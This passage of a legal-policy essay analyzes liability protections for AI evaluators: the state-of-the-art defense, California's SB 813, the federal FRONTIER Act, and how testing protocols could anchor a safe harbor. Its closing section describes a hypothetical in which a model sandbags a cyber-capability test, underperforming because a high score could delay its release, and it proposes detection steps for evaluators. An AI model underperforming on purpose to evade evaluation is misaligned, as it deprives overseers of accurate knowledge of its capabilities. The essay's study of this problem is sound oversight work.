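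The answer may be different if the developer that commissioned the test had the secret method. Schreiber's rule covers information that a defendant could reasonably have obtained, and an evaluator can ask its client how the client's own staff test the model. An evaluator that never asked would struggle to call the method inaccessible, while one that asked and was refused would have a better argument, especially if its report mentioned the refusal. An evaluator's own unpublished methods would count against it, since the rule covers what a defendant knew as well as what it should have known.

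Ignoring secret methods has a drawback, however. Whenever researchers publish a better method, they raise the standard for every evaluator, so evaluators as a group would be legally safer if less were published. This is close to Pashman's objection that an industry partly controls the state of the art by which courts judge it. Counting secret methods would remove that reason not to publish, but evaluators would then be liable for failing to use knowledge they could not get.

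### Proof and hindsight

Both Article 7(e) and Schreiber's rule make the defendant prove what was knowable. New Jersey Courts quote Schreiber's rule in their model jury instructions. Schreiber reasoned that the manufacturer is the expert, often tests its own product, and puts it on the market for profit. These reasons apply only partly to an evaluator. It knows far more about elicitation than a hospital does, but it did not release the model, and it made its profit from a testing fee.

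It is nearly impossible for an evaluator to prove that no method would have worked. A more manageable rule would require the hospital to name a method, and then require the evaluator to show either that it could not have obtained that method by the test date or that the method would have failed on this model.

An experiment could settle whether the method would have worked, provided the developer kept the exact version of the model and lets an expert use it. But an expert who already knows that the capability exists, and which task brings it out, has a large advantage over the original evaluator. A fairer experiment would give a new team the old model, 60 working days, and only the papers and software that were available at the time, without telling the team what anyone found later. It would cost about as much as the original evaluation.

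Courts can also reduce hindsight bias by relying on what people did before they knew the outcome. Hand gave great weight to the four tows that sheltered behind the breakwater, because their masters were impartial experts who had made the decision in the same conditions. For AI evaluation, the equivalent would be evidence of how other evaluators tested similar models in the same months.

In the Declomycin case, the experts disagreed about what the early research had shown. Feldman's expert cited a 1956 article reporting that tetracyclines, the antibiotic family that includes Declomycin, accumulated in the growing bones and teeth of mice. A 1959 article reported dark staining in 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses. The company's expert replied that findings from massive doses did not show what ordinary treatment would do, and that only controlled studies could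 have settled the matter. By one reading of this testimony, the connection between the drug and the staining was apparent only in hindsight.

The company's correspondence was harder to defend. On November 16, 1962, it wrote to the FDA proposing a warning about tooth discoloration for all its tetracycline products. It kept selling Declomycin without the warning until mid-December 1963, after the FDA had at first told it that there was practically no clinical evidence against that drug. Schreiber ordered a new trial because the trial judge had asked only what the company knew or should have known in 1960, when the child first took the drug, and had ignored what it learned while she was still taking it. An evaluator's internal messages could have a similar effect. If a staff member had recommended the retraining method in week three and a manager had rejected it as too expensive, the evaluator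 could not plausibly claim that the method was unavailable.

Schreiber's attention to dates raises a question about the evaluator's version of the defense too. A test of 60 working days lasts 12 weeks, so "the test date" could mean the first day or the last. A paper that appeared in week eight was not accessible when the evaluator planned its work, but it was when the evaluator signed the report. Using the signing date would encourage evaluators to keep reading during the test. It would also be harsh if the paper appeared the day before signing, unless the court allowed time to put the method into practice, as McGee's definition would.

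### Comparison with a compliance defense

The two defenses would protect different evaluators. The evaluator in the example followed its full protocol but overlooked a conference paper. A strong compliance defense would protect it, but a defense modeled on Article 7(e) would not. If the evaluator had instead skipped a third of the protocol, but nobody had yet found a method that would have revealed the capability, it would lose its compliance defense. It could still win with the state-of-the-art defense, even though it had been careless.

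The main attraction of the state-of-the-art defense is that the standard rises as soon as a better method becomes accessible, without a committee having to revise a protocol first. This matters because better elicitation can substantially raise a model's measured performance between one edition of a protocol and the next. Under this defense, an evaluator that follows the research and tries new methods improves its legal position as well as its results, whereas a compliance defense gives it no extra protection for work beyond the protocol.

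However, if overlooking one paper is enough to defeat the defense, an evaluator that adopts nine of ten new methods but misses the one that mattered may be no better protected than one that adopts none. A small organization might conclude that it can never read enough and turn down the riskiest work, which a safe harbor is meant to prevent. A standard based on feasibility is more forgiving because a jury can consider how much the evaluator did and what the missing step would have cost.

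A state-of-the-art defense is also harder to rely on in advance. At the end of day 60, an evaluator with a compliance defense can check its records against the protocol and get a reasonable idea of whether it is protected. Under a state-of-the-art defense, it would have to guess which methods a court will later call accessible and whether any of them would have worked.

Proving the state of the art would also cost more than proving compliance. An evaluator can show compliance largely from its own test logs, unless the protocol leaves much to judgment. To prove the state of the art, it would need experts on what the field knew in a particular month, and perhaps a second evaluation of the old model. It could win its case and still have spent more on experts than it earned from the test. Pashman expected such evidence to be "complicated, costly, confusing and time-consuming", and gave that as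 one reason to reject the defense altogether.

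## AI safe harbor bills and laws of 2025 and 2026

The American bills of 2025 and 2026 tend to favor the compliance defense. They tie legal protection to a certificate, an audit or a license, which a company can check in advance, rather than to what anyone could have known at the time. California's SB 813 originally proposed an affirmative defense for anyone sued over a certified AI system, but it became law as a rule about evidence. A bill in Congress would go much further by giving immunity to licensed organizations that assess the largest AI developers.

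### How SB 813 lost its shield

The March 26, 2025 version of State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill relied on private certifiers called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs). An applicant would give California's Attorney General a plan for auditing AI developers and addressing risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Attorney General could accept or reject the plan but not change it. An MRO could then certify AI models and applications, with help from outside "security vendors" that would probe them much as an evaluator does.

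A defendant sued over personal injury or property damage from an AI model could have defeated the claim by proving that the model held a certificate at the time of the injury, unless the claim was for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee read the wording as protecting the developer, any company that deployed the model, and even an end user. In its example, a company buys a certified self-driving system, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer for negligence.

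The defense depended on whether the certificate was in force on the day of the injury. Suppose the developer in the hospital's case had earned a certificate partly through the evaluator's 60 days of tests, and researchers had published a better elicitation method a month before the attack. The developer would still have had a defense against any claim for injury or property damage unless the MRO had withdrawn the certificate before the attack. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute warned the committee that the defense would apply even if the MRO had already begun decertification.

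By the committee's hearing on April 29, 2025, McNerney had agreed to a much weaker protection. It would cover only developers, and a certificate would create a rebuttable presumption that they had taken due care. An injured person could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The Texas rule under which Sarah Milburn lost was harder to overcome, because it required evidence that the federal seat-belt standard itself was inadequate. In California, one expert's testimony that a careful developer would have tested further might have been enough.

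By the summer of 2026, the bill no longer contained even the presumption. The MROs had become independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems or developers, and a new state commission was to write standards for AI auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists no liability protection in the bill's June 16 version. The committee's amendments, prepared for a July 1 hearing, added a sentence about lawsuits. Later changes removed the commission and gave its remaining work to the state's Government Operations Agency, but kept the sentence with small edits.

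CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law signed on September 9, 2026. Section 8898.4(b) of the Government Code applies when someone claims that a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of an AI system or model caused harm. In such a case, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. Failing to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability, and developers do not have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). The agency has until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for IVOs, so defendants may have few qualifying audits to cite before then.

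This is close to the ordinary American rule that compliance is evidence of reasonable care. It is also roughly what Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed any special defense, wanted in 2025. The wording might still make a small difference. Calling an audit relevant should help a defendant put it before the jury. Saying that it is not conclusive may stop a California judge from ending a case based on compliance alone, which a comment to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* allows when the standard is recent, specific and well made. Section 8898.4(b) also covers audits that found problems, so a hospital could presumably use it to show the jury that an audit had found a weakness the developer never fixed.

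Evaluators gain almost nothing from these measures. The March 2025 wording did not confine the defense to developers, so an evaluator sued over an injury from a certified model could at least have tried to claim it. The April amendment removed that option. Under the signed law, the hospital would be complaining that the evaluator missed a capability, rather than that it developed, modified or used a model in a way that caused harm. An evaluator that retrains a model during elicitation does modify it, but it normally keeps the retrained copy to itself, and the attacker in the hospital's case used the version that the developer released. The evaluator could still offer its compliance with a protocol as evidence of care, as it could before the law passed.

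### The argument over certification

A group of academics and civil society experts supported the original bill, telling the Senate committee that AI's capabilities change too unpredictably for traditional agencies to regulate. They argued that independent experts could write strong standards and still answer to the government. McNerney also wanted experts who could "nimbly adapt" as the technology changed.

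Because certification was voluntary, a defense in court would have given developers a strong reason to pay for an audit and accept an MRO's corrections. Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, proposed a similar but narrower incentive in 2025. Under his plan for private governance of frontier AI, private bodies authorized and overseen by government would certify developers that opted in, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of the models. If the hospital's attacker was a customer, the developer would be protected from the suit. Someone hurt while using a model as intended could presumably still sue. The first version of SB 813 did not distinguish between harm from misuse and harm from intended use.

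Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, argues for a competitive market of independent verifiers. It says AI models are becoming more capable faster than people are learning to control them. The Senate committee noted that Fathom hoped to become an MRO itself, which gave it an interest in the bill's outcome.

The Senate committee expected SB 813 to produce a "check-the-box" approach to safety. It compared the bill with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers of powerful models to adopt certain safeguards as a minimum, whereas SB 813 would have left a certified developer with no further liability to avoid by doing more than certification required.

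The committee also thought the defense would discourage companies from investigating dangers. A company that deployed a certified model lost its protection only if its misconduct was intentional. A court might find intent if the company investigated a danger and carried on, so a company that never investigated would be more likely to keep its protection. Ordinary negligence law, by contrast, encourages investigation, because a defendant can be liable for a danger it should have discovered.

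The committee's warning that competing certifiers would lower their standards is harder to assess, because Fathom had told it that probably only a handful of organizations had the expertise to qualify. But even with only two certifiers, a developer could choose the more lenient one. The bill partly addressed this by letting the Attorney General revoke an MRO's designation if its methods became obsolete or if a model it had certified caused significant harm. However, the committee doubted that the Attorney General's office could monitor the certifiers, and revoking a designation after a disaster would be too late to protect the people already harmed.

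Industry groups opposed the bill for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" had no objective meaning. That would have been a problem for the safe harbor too, because a certificate gives a developer little certainty if nobody knows what the certifier must check. The technology trade association TechNet wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

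Most of the Senate committee's objections no longer applied as the protection weakened, because a developer that can still lose a negligence case has a reason to do more than its certificate requires. By 2026 the dispute had shifted to who should write the standards. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported SB 813 because it kept technical requirements out of the statute, where they might become obsolete before anyone applied them. The Chamber replied that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field. TechNet feared conflicting state systems and cited an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut.

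Fathom remained the sponsor after the shield was removed, so it evidently thought a public system for designating verifiers was worth having anyway. It is less clear whether developers will pay for a voluntary audit that helps them so little in court. The Senate committee had suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough incentive.

### The federal shield for licensed assessors

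On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) if their revenue exceeded $500 million. Because developers would have to take part, they would need no incentive. The draft instead offered legal protection to the IVOs, which could otherwise decline the work.

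The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* says in one sentence that IVOs are immune from claims of loss from an AI model they have audited. It mentions no exception for carelessness or deliberate wrongdoing, and it does not make the immunity depend on how the IVO did its work. IVOs would be held to standards through their licenses. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, would set standards of practice for IVOs, according to the Assembly committee's account of the draft, and could suspend or revoke the license of one that broke the act's requirements.

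For three years, the same draft would have overridden state laws aimed specifically at AI model development. But it expressly preserved common-law remedies, so the hospital could still have sued the developer for negligence.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a more detailed version of these provisions on July 23. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an IVO only for "very large" frontier developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months. The IVO would assess whether a developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licenses.

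#### Who is covered

An IVO is immune if it held a license at the time of the assessment. It may subcontract some of the work to specialists, such as an evaluator that tests for cyber capability. A subcontractor must "stand in the place of" the IVO and meet every obligation that applies to the work, but the immunity clause names only IVOs. To claim immunity, the subcontractor would have to argue that standing in the IVO's place gives it the IVO's protection as well as the IVO's duties, and a court could easily disagree.

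Other outside examiners have a weaker claim to immunity. The bill requires a wider group of developers to hire third parties each year to audit whether they follow their own frameworks, but the immunity clause mentions neither those auditors nor evaluators that developers hire directly. The evaluator in the hospital's case, which worked for the developer without a license, would have no protection.

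#### Which claims it blocks

The immunity covers all claims under federal or state law for losses related to "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model the IVO assessed. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as helping to create a cyber or biological weapon in ways not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

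An attack on one hospital would probably fall below both thresholds, so even a licensed IVO could face the hospital's lawsuit. Oddly, the immunity would apply if the same model helped attackers shut down hundreds of hospitals at a cost of $2 billion. An IVO might argue that a smaller attack also counts because the underlying risk could have led to a catastrophe, but the definition refers to a single incident, which makes that argument difficult. The sentence in the June summary has no threshold and would have blocked suits over either attack.

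Where the immunity applies, it also bars claims by parties other than the victims. A developer that paid damages after a catastrophe could not recover them from the IVO, because that would also be a claim for loss related to the catastrophe. But a developer could still sue over a fall in its share price after an unfavorable report, because no catastrophe would have occurred.

#### The exception for willful misconduct

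The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a 2005 law protecting makers of vaccines and other products used in public health emergencies. The definition, which gross carelessness does not meet, requires the IVO to have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without legal or factual justification, and in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit.

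The bill also requires the injured person to sue in federal court and prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than the usual "more likely than not" standard. The IVO does not have to hand over any documents until it has had a chance to seek dismissal and the court has ruled on any such request. The injured person may therefore have to describe the IVO's wrongful purpose before seeing the internal messages that would reveal it.

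As a matter of law, an IVO does not commit willful misconduct if it acts consistently with its obligations under the section and with all the Under Secretary's applicable regulations, guidelines and recommendations. Following even nonbinding guidance could therefore help an IVO defeat a claim. An IVO that departed from that guidance once would lose this complete defense, but the injured person would still have to prove the rest of the claim.

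Suppose an IVO's staff watch a model complete most of an attack on a hospital network, and a manager leaves the result out of the report to please the developer. Attackers later use the model to disable hundreds of hospitals, causing $2 billion in damage and 60 patient deaths. The hospitals cannot recover their financial losses from the IVO, even if they can prove what the manager did. The patients' families can sue, and the compliance rule does not protect the IVO, because the bill forbids it to knowingly omit material information. The families might still fail to prove that pleasing a client counts as a "wrongful purpose". If the IVO had missed the capability because it ran each test only once, nobody could sue it, even if a guideline recommended more attempts.

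#### Discipline through licensing

The bill's shield for ordinary negligence depends on the IVO's license, not on the care taken in a particular assessment, so it is not strictly a safe harbor for following a protocol. The bill relies on the licensing authority to maintain standards. To get a license, an applicant must show how it will keep its methods current as the technology changes. The Under Secretary must revoke the license on finding that those methods have become obsolete, that the IVO has departed from its plan in ways that materially impair its work, or that models it verified fail to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. An IVO can avoid revocation on the last ground by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out.

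Losing its license would end an IVO's business under the act, but it would not undo the immunity for earlier assessments, which depends on the license the IVO held when it made them. The bill's enforcement subsection sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for developers, with each day counting separately, but sets none for IVOs.

The best argument for such a broad shield is that it would keep careful organizations in the market at little cost to victims, since few assessors could pay for a billion-dollar catastrophe anyway. But that argument supports a cap on damages equally well, and it does not justify shielding an IVO from financial liability for a deliberate omission.

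Some of the companies that would pay for audits have wanted auditors to be held accountable for their mistakes. The Assembly committee quotes a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups opposing AB 1405, a companion bill on registering AI auditors. The groups wanted a system that made auditors "subject to reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. The FRONTIER Act would remove the legal consequences of negligence in the gravest cases but keep them in less serious ones.

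The bill's prospects are uncertain. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there. When the June draft appeared, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on AI companies.

### The protections compared

| Bill or law | Who is protected | What earns the protection | Strength | Exceptions and limits |
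|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 version | Anyone sued over injury or property damage from a certified model | A certificate in force at the time of the injury | Affirmative defense | Intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, April 2025 amendments | Developers | A certificate in force at the time of the injury | Rebuttable presumption of due care | Gives way to admissible evidence that the court finds contrary |
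| SB 813, signed September 9, 2026 | Defendants sued over developing, modifying or using AI | An audit that followed an identified standard | Evidence for the court to weigh | Never conclusive |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 4, 2026 | Licensed IVOs | Having audited the model | Immunity | None in the official summary |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced July 23, 2026 | Licensed IVOs; subcontractors doubtful | A license held at the time of the assessment | Immunity from claims over catastrophes | Death or serious physical injury from willful misconduct, which an IVO that followed all applicable rules and guidance cannot have committed |

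## Which testing protocols count, and what it takes to have followed one

None of these bills and laws sets out a testing protocol. Each leaves an agency, a certifier or the auditors themselves to decide what a proper assessment involves, so the protection depends on a document that someone else has yet to write or choose.

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but critics of the law say that AI auditing, unlike accounting, has no such standards yet. Kalkar and colleagues find that lawmakers acknowledge the lack of standards in many of the new state and federal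 bills and borrow from existing guidance to fill the gap.

Research on AI audits gives the critics some support. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents and studied the 58 on auditing how the parts of an AI system work together. Fewer than 5% of the 58 (two at most) referred to an established standard or certification. The documents described more than 28 approaches to auditing and assessed 33 different qualities. These figures probably understate what exists today, because the search took place in November 2024 and left out standards published by two of the main international bodies. About two-thirds of the documents also proposed a method without applying it. Still, nothing in the review suggests that auditors had settled on a common procedure.

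If a legislature gave a safe harbor to any evaluator that met the Illinois wording, experts in the hospital's case would argue about which practices were generally accepted, much as they would without a safe harbor.

### Who can recognize a protocol

A legislature can avoid that argument by naming a protocol in the statute. Everyone then knows which document counts, but replacing an outdated step requires another vote. Legislatures more often give the choice to an agency. For example, a pilot program that Connecticut created in May 2026 lets the state select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards the state sets.

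The obvious federal source of testing protocols is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes technical guidance that is mostly voluntary. NIST can also influence the standards that private bodies adopt. In a project announced in March 2025, NIST (2025) collects comments on a topic, writes a thorough preliminary text called a "zero draft", and submits it to private standards organizations as a proposal for a voluntary standard. A safe harbor statute could later name the finished standard.

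The European Union has a more formal version of this process. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard and then publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. From then on, a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the AI Act requirements the standard covers. The presumption helps a company satisfy regulators, but it doesn't prevent an injured person from suing.

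A profession can also set its own standards, as accountants long did. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The new body would write standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation, but the government would have the final say on the standards. Specialists could then update a protocol quickly without having complete control over the terms of their own immunity.

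Developers also want a say in testing protocols. OpenAI published its advice on third-party evaluations in the hope of informing emerging standards, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, has described how its member firms use outside assessments. Developers know best what access is practical and how their models behave under test, but they also have an interest in tests that are short, cheap and easy to pass. A court asked to respect a protocol would want to know how much of it came from the companies whose models it covers.

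An evaluator and a developer can choose a protocol by contract, but the contract would bind only the two of them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that agreements between evaluators and developers cover legal protections and safe harbor, along with access, security and independence.

### What the existing documents require

For a safe harbor, the most important difference between existing documents is what an evaluator must do to follow them. Some describe how to run a test, a few address how hard to search for a capability, and many cover only the evaluator's independence or report.

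NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft, NIST AI 800-2, that comes fairly close to a testing protocol. The draft, released in January 2026, covers how to choose a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), run it, and analyze and report the results. NIST intends it partly for third-party evaluators, but compliance is voluntary.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments that counts the EU as one member, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. For elicitation, it instructs evaluators to divide the test items into three sets. They use the first, of perhaps two to five items, to become familiar with the model's behavior. They use the second, typically 70–80% of the items, to improve prompts and settings. They keep the rest hidden until the final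 test, because tuning prompts on the same items that produce the reported score can inflate it. They should also record every change they make, why they made it and how it affected the results.

These steps cover how to search properly but not how long to search. The network tells evaluators to run several trials of each item and to balance the number of trials against their budget. It leaves open whether a version of an evaluation that uses less computing power still counts as good practice. An evaluator with a small budget could therefore follow every instruction and still stop early.

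The network's document also excludes tests of AI agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks. It doesn't cover attempts to get around a model's safeguards or studies of uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something. The hospital's evaluator was testing whether a model could break into a computer network, which requires tools and many steps. A safe harbor tied to this document might not cover the most important part of that test.

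NIST is drafting guidance that fills some of the gaps. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft on uplift, released on November 24 and open for public comment until February 22. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes an August draft that sets out four stages for designing an assessment to suit an organization's own objectives. Because each organization ends up with a different test, two evaluators could both follow the framework but put very different amounts of effort into searching for a capability.

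The clearest demands for effort come from early guidelines on elicitation by the nonprofit evaluator METR (2024). METR called for giving the model at least basic further training in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. The model should also have the best available tools, including a command line, and evaluators should ideally do as much elicitation as possible. METR described these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation under them.

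Developers that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation in their model evaluations, with techniques that reduce the risk of missing a capability or of the model deceptively underperforming. The code requires a high level of effort but specifies few definite steps, and it places the duty on the developer.

Most of the remaining documents concern organizations or reports. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, specifies how an organization should manage its AI work. Certification doesn't mean that anyone has tested a particular model for a dangerous capability. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that issue those certificates. In AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organizations, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency but leaves the choice of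 tests to the evaluator. In its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED asks evaluators to disclose details such as a test's purpose and the kind of use it represents.

The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the fourth and highest level, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. The first level matches the best of current practice, the second is a near-term goal for the leading developers, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth. Under the proposal, auditors would follow a standard process but choose their own methods, so a court could not tell from an assurance level whether 60 days of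 testing was enough.

| Document | Test steps | Elicitation effort | Independence or reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Yes, for automated benchmarks | Guidance on improving performance | Reporting |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Yes, but not for agents | Method, but no minimum amount | Detailed records |
| NIST AI 200-2 (draft) | A method for designing a test | Left to the organization | Varies with the design |
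| METR guidelines | Some | A basic minimum, then as much as possible | Not the main concern |
| EU code of practice | Few | At least state of the art | Both, mainly for developers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | No | Management of the organization |
| AEF-1 | No | No | Both |
| AI Assurance Levels | Standard process, but auditors choose methods | No fixed amount | Both |

No document in the table combines definite steps for testing an AI agent with a definite amount of elicitation and rules on independence. A legislature could draw on several of them, but it would have to rewrite them to fit together. Most of the documents use words such as "should" and "consider", which suit advice to engineers. If immunity depended on those words, a court would have to decide whether an evaluator had considered something enough.

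### Proving that an evaluator followed the protocol

California's AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. It also requires them to sign a statement of conformity and backs that requirement with sanctions. A false statement could also help a client that relied on it sue for misrepresentation. Having to sign discourages auditors from claiming work they skipped, but signing honestly is much easier when the standard has a definite meaning.

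A detailed checklist makes compliance easier to prove. Suppose the protocol required the hospital's evaluator to attempt each task 100 times, revise its prompts in three rounds and retrain the model once. The evaluator could prove from its logs that it had done all of this, perhaps before trial. If the protocol required only adequate elicitation, the evaluator could replace a useless third round of prompts with a promising new tool, but it would have to persuade a court that its work was adequate even though a later team had found the capability.

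The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that broad standards are easier to write than precise rules but harder to apply, because someone has to work out what they mean in each case. Precise rules are therefore worth the effort when the same situation comes up often. By that reasoning, a checklist suits the parts of AI testing that recur in every evaluation, such as separating test items and keeping logs, while a broad duty better suits deciding what to try next on an unfamiliar model.

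Even a good checklist can be too rigid. The network calls its 70–80% share for tuning a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items usually matters more. An evaluator with a very large set would not need to use such a large share for tuning. If a statute made that percentage a condition of the safe harbor, the evaluator would have to follow it anyway or risk losing protection.

A long checklist also makes perfect compliance unlikely. If a protocol has 200 steps and a careful evaluator has an independent 99.5% chance of getting each one right, the chance of a flawless evaluation is 0.995^200, or about 37%. A hospital's lawyers would look for any error, even a mislabeled log file. The safe harbor could excuse departures that could not have affected the result, but the parties would then argue about which ones could have.

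Evaluators sometimes depart from a protocol through no fault of their own. An evaluator can't retrain a model if the developer refuses permission, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that a contract may not anticipate every form of access the work will require. If any missed step ended the protection, a developer could take away an evaluator's safe harbor by refusing one request. But an evaluator shouldn't be able to issue an unqualified report when a refusal has kept it from doing a large part of the test. A sensible rule would protect the evaluator only for the conclusions its access allowed, and require it to disclose what it could not do. Kalkar and colleagues recommend something similar for IVO findings, which would apply only to the version, uses and conditions listed in the verification record and would note any exclusions.

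The evaluator also needs to keep its evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that developers can undermine an assessment's independence by having too much control over the evaluator's notes and records. Such control could also ruin the evaluator's legal defense. If the logs stay on the developer's computers, the evaluator may have to ask the developer for proof that it followed the protocol while the developer is facing its own lawsuit.

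METR's combination of a required minimum and a duty to do more might be a useful model for a law. The law could firmly protect an evaluator for the listed steps and treat anything beyond them as a question of reasonable care. The evaluator could then prove part of its case at little expense, but it would still face a trial over the rest. That would be fairly close to treating compliance as evidence.

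### The PIP breast implants

Checklists are most problematic when an evaluator completes one and still has reason to doubt the result. European courts faced this problem after Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) collapsed. PIP was a French breast implant maker that TÜV Rheinland had assessed.

European law did not require a government agency to approve the implants before sale. PIP instead hired TÜV, a private certifier that the German authorities had designated for the purpose, to assess its quality system. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing each visit in advance. It did not inspect PIP's business records or have the implants tested. PIP had approval to use a medical silicone gel but filled many implants with a cheaper industrial one. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted that employees hid the evidence before TÜV arrived. French inspectors uncovered the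 fraud in 2010. PIP became insolvent, and a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. With the manufacturer bankrupt, she sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that if TÜV had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have found that PIP was not using the approved gel.

The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the medical devices directive required of a certifier. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (Case C-219/15, 2017), the court held that TÜV had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to fulfill its obligations. The court also held that certifiers were there to protect the devices' users, but it left damages to national law.

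The German courts found no warning signs that should have made TÜV look further, and Schmitt lost. In France, however, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013 to distributors and to women who had received the implants. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015, finding that TÜV had met its obligations. In 2018 the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned the appeal ruling and sent the case to the Paris appeal court, which found in May 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

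French judges took more than seven years to reach that finding. An evaluator under a similarly broad duty might wait as long to learn whether it had done enough.

The EU responded partly by making the duty more specific. Its 2017 medical device regulation requires certifiers to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of its products. A certifier can prove that it made the visit, and the visits and tests make it harder for a manufacturer to hide the wrong gel. But no list of required checks can cover every way of hiding a defect, so the duty to follow up on suspicious evidence remains useful.

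### When a model seems to hide an ability

A model may conceal its abilities from an AI evaluator by performing badly on purpose during a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and the developer may not know it is happening.

Suppose that on day 40 of the hospital's case, the model finishes the hardest stage of a simulated network attack but repeatedly fails an easier stage it had completed the week before. In one attempt, its written reasoning refers to the task as a test and mentions that a high score could delay its release. The protocol requires the evaluator to record successes and failures, so the evaluator records a failure, completes the remaining 20 days, and reports that it found no dangerous cyber capability.

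Under a pure checklist, the evaluator keeps its protection. Under a rule modeled on *Schmitt*, it would have had no general duty to look for sandbagging, but the strange failures and the written reasoning would have required it to investigate. The argument for such a duty is stronger here than it was against TÜV, because the evaluator tested the model itself and had the suspicious result in its own logs, while TÜV assessed a factory's paperwork and procedures.

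The network already asks evaluators to take some of these steps. It asks them to read the records of failed or unusual attempts, report any sign that a model has recognized a test, and discuss how this might affect the results. It also asks them to find out why if their scores differ substantially from those the developer or others have published. These instructions fall short of a full duty to act, because an evaluator could report its suspicion and leave the question unresolved. The network also warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

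A requirement to take "all the steps necessary" would frighten a small evaluator, because it could always do more. For sandbagging, a protocol could list reasonable first steps: repeating the task without the clues that it is a test, briefly retraining the model on successful attempts, and asking the developer whether its own staff have seen better results. A sudden improvement after a little retraining would suggest that the model already had the ability. If nothing changed, the evaluator would have much better reason to believe that the failure was real, though not proof.

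If the duty applied only to warnings an evaluator had noticed, evaluators would have a reason not to look for them. An evaluator that reads every log will find dozens of oddities, most of them caused by software errors or unclear instructions, while one that reads only the final scores will find none. The protocol would therefore need to require a minimum review, such as reading every failed attempt at the most dangerous tasks. The evaluator would then be responsible for any warnings this review should have revealed, even if it skipped the review.

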